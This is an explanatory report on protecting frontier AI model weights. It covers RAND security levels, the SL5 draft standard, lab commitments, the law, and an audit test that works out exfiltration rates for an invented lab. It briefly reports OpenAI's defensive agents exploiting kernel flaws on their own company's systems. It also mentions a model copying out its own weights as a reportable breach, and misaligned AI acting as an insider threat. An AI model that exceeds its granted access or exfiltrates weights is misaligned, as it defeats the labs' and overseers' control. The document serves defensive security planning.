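A lab is more likely to find all the flaws in its own services than in the kernel, because those services are far smaller and the lab can simplify them. It should still repeat the search whenever it gets a stronger model.

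### Who gains more

Defenders have three main advantages. They have the source code and configuration of their own systems, while an outsider has to guess at much of both. A frontier lab can use its newest model months before outsiders have anything similar. Defenders also have the authority to change their systems, so they can remove a risky service instead of fixing its flaws one by one.

Attackers, however, need only one working route, and they can use flaws that already have patches on any system where the patch hasn't been installed. They also don't have to test their work as carefully as defenders, because a bad patch can stop a training run, while an attacker whose exploit fails may lose only one attempt. Kroah-Hartman's slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* show the mean time to exploit falling from 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2024 and turning negative in 2026. He concludes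 that the usual cycle of finding, disclosing, patching and deploying was designed for slower attackers, who no longer exist.

VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic, which is some evidence against alarm. But Anthropic had reported those flaws, often with a fix available, so the figure doesn't measure how many others attackers have found on their own.

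Defenders can benefit when attackers use similar models, because fixing the flaws those models find also removes many of the attackers' exploits. OpenAI reports that Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found by GPT-5.5 two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and five of the six registered Firefox entries were withdrawn. A fix helps only if it reaches users in time, and it doesn't help against an attacker whose model or method finds different flaws.

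Using AI models to find vulnerabilities probably helps a frontier lab more than its attackers in the lab's own code, where the lab can search first and deploy a fix the same day. In the Linux kernel and other shared software, attackers have the advantage until maintainers patch the flaws and distributions ship the patches.

### Risks of defensive testing

A collection of unpatched flaws is itself a target for theft. Someone who stole OpenAI's October results before the fixes arrived would have had hundreds of working root exploits without paying to find them. Anthropic's ledger covers about 30,600 findings that the company has not made public. A lab's record of routes to its own weights would be even more useful to a thief. The lab should encrypt these records, keep them off the clusters they describe, and delete each exploit once it has confirmed the fix. Testing agents should be able to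 add findings but not read earlier ones.

Agents used for defence need enough access that they could also do harm, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems*, reports that CISA's list of exploited flaws now includes two that those agents used, one in the Linux kernel and one in JFrog's software. A test copy of the clusters should therefore contain random numbers instead of weights, hold no credentials that work elsewhere, and have no connection to the internet or the real clusters. Any checks on the real clusters should use fixed scripts that people have reviewed.

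Restricting access to the strongest models keeps them from some defenders as well as some attackers. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Glasswing began with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Other security teams can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. The Hacker News describes a test of Opus 5.5's safeguards with 50 hacking tasks. Without verification, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 at the level meant for defensive work and none at the level for authorised attack testing, where the model completed 34. A team with only defensive access can analyse flaws and respond to incidents, but would struggle to test its own security boundaries as an intruder would.

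Frontier labs have their own models, but the companies and volunteers who write the labs' schedulers, drivers and storage software may not. A lab can search that software for vulnerabilities itself if it has the source code, and otherwise it can ask suppliers what testing they have done.

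## Judging whether a lab's protection is good enough

A lab can adopt most of these defences and still leave its weights easy to steal, because one forgotten copy or one credential with too much access can let an attacker bypass the rest. Its board, its customers and regulators therefore need a way to judge the whole system. The usual standard is the five security levels that RAND defined in 2024, before AI made kernel exploits easy to produce.

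### RAND's five levels

Each level's definition names the attackers a system should stop, and its benchmark lists the measures that RAND's experts thought a lab would need at minimum. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures for weights added at this level | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, an access log, encryption where practical | Not specified |
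| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, monitoring of every copy | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated machines, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, trial thefts of the lab's own weights | 4 |
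| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, no way to recover lost keys, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND expected the benchmarks to need correction and said they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

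### Does SL3 still stop an SL3 attacker?

A lab that meets RAND's benchmark for SL3 may no longer meet the definition of SL3, which has not changed since 2024. RAND assumed that SL3 attackers might have a few zero-days, and asked for two independent layers of security. At SL4 it asked for four, because states have large numbers of zero-days. With AI, a criminal syndicate can now almost afford large numbers of root exploits, so by RAND's reasoning a lab needs something close to four layers to stop SL3 attackers.

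Those layers also have to be independent. Two nested containers on the same kernel count as one layer, because a single kernel flaw defeats both.

Several SL4 measures should therefore move down to SL3, especially isolated storage, hardware limits on output and hardware protection for logs, because they still work after an intruder has gained root. Shielding against stray radio signals can stay at SL4, since a kernel exploit doesn't help anyone pick them up. Other measures should move down because they have become cheap. RAND didn't expect a security team to be able to discover zero-days until SL4, and put a proactive search for them at SL5, but any frontier lab can now afford both.

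When a lab says that it meets SL3, an auditor should ask whether it means the 2024 list of measures or today's criminal syndicates.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier labs, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. It wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to do so within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

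Thiergart and colleagues wrote an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the text of each control and adds guidance for a particular use. This one covers 43 controls in 10 families, from access control to supply chains. A lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which later versions of the overlay will map to SL5.

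For shared clusters, the most important control is to make the GPU (or other AI chip) a separate security domain from its host. The chip controls which memory the host can read, and even root access on the host can't override this. The chip also has to reject unsigned code, encrypt its traffic with other chips and prove its identity to them without relying on the host. Labs would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. Current chips don't meet all these requirements.

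The whole SL5 network has no outside connection. New data stays in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening for poisoned examples and other attacks. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

The draft lets labs choose many values themselves, including the outbound data rate and how often to run theft tests. Two labs could both follow it and differ a hundredfold in how fast their weights could leak. It also has no measures specific to misaligned AI, although it includes AI models among possible insiders, and many of its defences against states would also help against misaligned AI.

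### What the labs promise

Anthropic has published the most about its own shortcomings. It concedes in its August risk report that its security is not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. RAND's SL3 also covers sophisticated insiders and Anthropic's safeguards do not, so Anthropic probably falls short of SL3 for that reason alone.

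Some of Anthropic's measures go beyond SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) notes that the company allows only approved programs to run, which RAND asks for at SL4. Its limits on outbound traffic are close to another SL4 measure, but the network enforces them, while RAND calls for hardware enforcement.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also reports the delay, along with a new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model for research. A delay gives staff time to fix problems, but outsiders can judge its value only if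 Anthropic publishes what it fixed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for any model that reaches, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this principle unusual among labs but finds the details vague or missing. It adds that a lab may never evaluate some internal models, so nobody would know if one crossed the threshold. The changes OpenAI announced after the July intrusion, such as virtual machines for untrusted code and a 30-minute limit for resolving severe alerts, are much easier to check than the framework.

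Google DeepMind ties its recommendations to RAND's security levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticised version 2.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework for recommending only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Version 3.0, from September 2025, kept SL2 for those models and recommended SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research. DeepMind's scale is the clearest of the three, but SL2 does not cover attacks by insiders or criminal syndicates, and easily obtained exploits have made both groups more dangerous.

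### Where outsiders place them

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the director of Palisade Research guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022. In May 2025, Thiergart thought, based on her dealings with the companies, that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4 and others far behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026.

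The latest estimate comes from security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal's account of the story, two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the reviews without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the rating's precision, but Anthropic's own August report supports a similar conclusion.

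None of these estimates rests on a published test, and the people making them have connections in common. The estimates have also barely changed in almost three years. Labs may still have improved their security over that time, because attackers have become stronger and a lab has to keep improving to stay at SL3.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which is voluntary. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders.

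Under the code, a lab should keep a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and use confidential computing where feasible. It should also harden interfaces and test its security regularly. A lab may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days. Models no more capable than one that anybody can download are exempt from the security commitment.

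California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. They may therefore not have to report that someone has quietly copied a model.

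New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident.

None of these laws refers to a RAND security level or requires a lab to show what an intruder with root access could reach, so a lab can comply with all three and still fail the test below.

### A procedure for auditors

An auditor should start with records, and check each one against the systems themselves:

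- **Copies.** The lab lists every copy of its frontier weights, including versions without safety training and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave. The auditor searches storage for large files missing from the list.
- **Permissions.** The lab lists every person, program and agent that can read, change or export weights, or alter the rules for doing so. The auditor compares this with the access logs.
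- **Exits.** The lab supplies its outbound limits and a year of traffic totals from its switches and gateways.
- **Keys.** The lab supplies the key service's rules, with a history of who changed them.
- **Speed.** The lab shows how long it took to patch the last five kernel flaws that gave root, and to respond to its last ten severe alerts.
- **Recovery.** The lab shows the result of its latest attempt to restore a checkpoint from an offline copy.

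The main test assumes that the kernel has already failed. The lab first plants a decoy checkpoint, made of random numbers, wherever it keeps real ones. The auditor then chooses one machine at random from each pool and gives the test team root on it. AI agents can look for attack routes in a test copy of the cluster before people confirm them on the real one. The security staff on duty shouldn't know when the test will happen.

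From each machine, the team tries to read the decoy, alter it and send it out. The team makes one fast transfer and one slow enough to avoid triggering the daily alarm. A second round starts with a researcher's login instead of root.

| Question | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| What can the intruder read? | No usable weights, and no credential or key that opens them |
| What can the intruder alter? | No saved checkpoint, training data, approved software or central log. Staff notice changes to a running job and can undo them. |
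| What can the intruder send out? | Less than the smallest useful copy before staff cut the connection |
| Did anyone notice? | Staff who didn't know about the test raised the alarm from records the intruder couldn't change |

A training server without confidential computing can't pass the first row. The auditor should record that as a failure and give more weight to the limits on sending.

The third row needs a number. A cautious estimate of the smallest useful copy is a hundredth of the model's full size, which allows for 100-fold compression of a 16-bit model. The amount that can leave is the outbound limit multiplied by the time staff take to respond. A lab can therefore pass with a loose limit if its staff respond quickly, or with a slower response if the limit is tight.

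### An invented lab

Suppose a lab claims to meet SL3. Its best model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight, so the smallest useful copy is 20 GB. The weight servers can send 100 megabits per second in total, and the research cluster can send 1 gigabit per second. Staff notice a fast transfer and cut it off after 70 minutes.

| Root on | Could read | Could alter | Could send in 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
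| A host for evaluation agents | Nothing sensitive | Nothing outside the host | Nothing |
| A research machine | A five-month-old copy of the model, unencrypted and missing from the lab's list | The container image that training jobs request by tag | 525 GB |
| An inference host with confidential computing | Encrypted weights only | Nothing saved, though it could stop the service | 52.5 GB |

The first machine passes and the other two fail. From the research machine, a thief could compress the old copy 16-fold and send all 125 GB in about 17 minutes. A saboteur could replace the training image and wait for the next job to load it.

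The inference host fails only the test for sending data out, but that failure still matters because an attacker who broke into the serving program could read the weights. The lab would pass if it cut the outbound limit below 38 megabits per second or responded within 26 minutes.

The lab has confidential computing, an SL4 measure, but it has missed a copy of its weights that it should already be monitoring at SL2. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. The auditor should therefore report the easiest route to the weights instead of an average score. The lab should remove the old copy first, then make jobs request images by hash, tighten the limit and repeat the test on different machines.

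Passing the test would not prove that the lab meets SL4 or even SL3, because the test doesn't cover bribery, break-ins or tampered hardware. Those need separate tests.

### What it costs in research speed

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow research. Some insisted that a lab can't protect its weights without cutting the number of people who can access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They disagreed just as strongly about limits on output. RAND thinks restricted interfaces would let labs cut access with much less harm to research.

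Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of government secrecy programmes would reduce labs' productivity too much. She also says that US clearances are too slow for the industry and that many key technical staff are not US citizens. The draft standard accommodates some of these concerns by letting researchers and agents run experimental code outside the weight enclaves before it has passed a full human review.

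A lab can also limit the burden of security by protecting some models more heavily than others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes first defending the internal models that pose more risk than the lab's best public model against state agencies. The lab could then learn which rules hinder researchers before extending them to everyone. This is sensible as long as ordinary research machines can't reach the protected models.

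Some security measures cause less delay than they seem to. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Permanent restrictions on daily work could cause more delay, but no lab has published a measurement of this.

### Can companies reach SL5 alone?

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The Palisade director guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a company's budget, and thought that commercial incentives might lead some labs to reach SL4 but not SL5. Nevo, who led the RAND study, says these incentives fall short because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

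Nevo proposes a national programme that includes government-owned SL5 datacentres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also wants intelligence agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days and insider credentials. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that lab security is a national responsibility, not a private business decision.

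Governments have resources that companies can't buy. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable states, and list this as an open question. They also note that government-certified encryption devices and trusted chip factories are normally available only to the government and its contractors.

But government involvement doesn't guarantee security. According to the Palisade talk, Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter through less secure contractors, and also stole 22 million US personnel records, including the background checks of people with security clearances. Putting several labs' weights in one government facility would also create a more valuable target.

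There is a strong case for government help with vetting staff, sharing intelligence and resisting physical attacks by states, but a much weaker one for help with the failures in the invented lab. A company needs no new law or clearance system to find forgotten copies of its weights, separate its clusters, limit outbound traffic and test what an attacker with root on one machine can reach.
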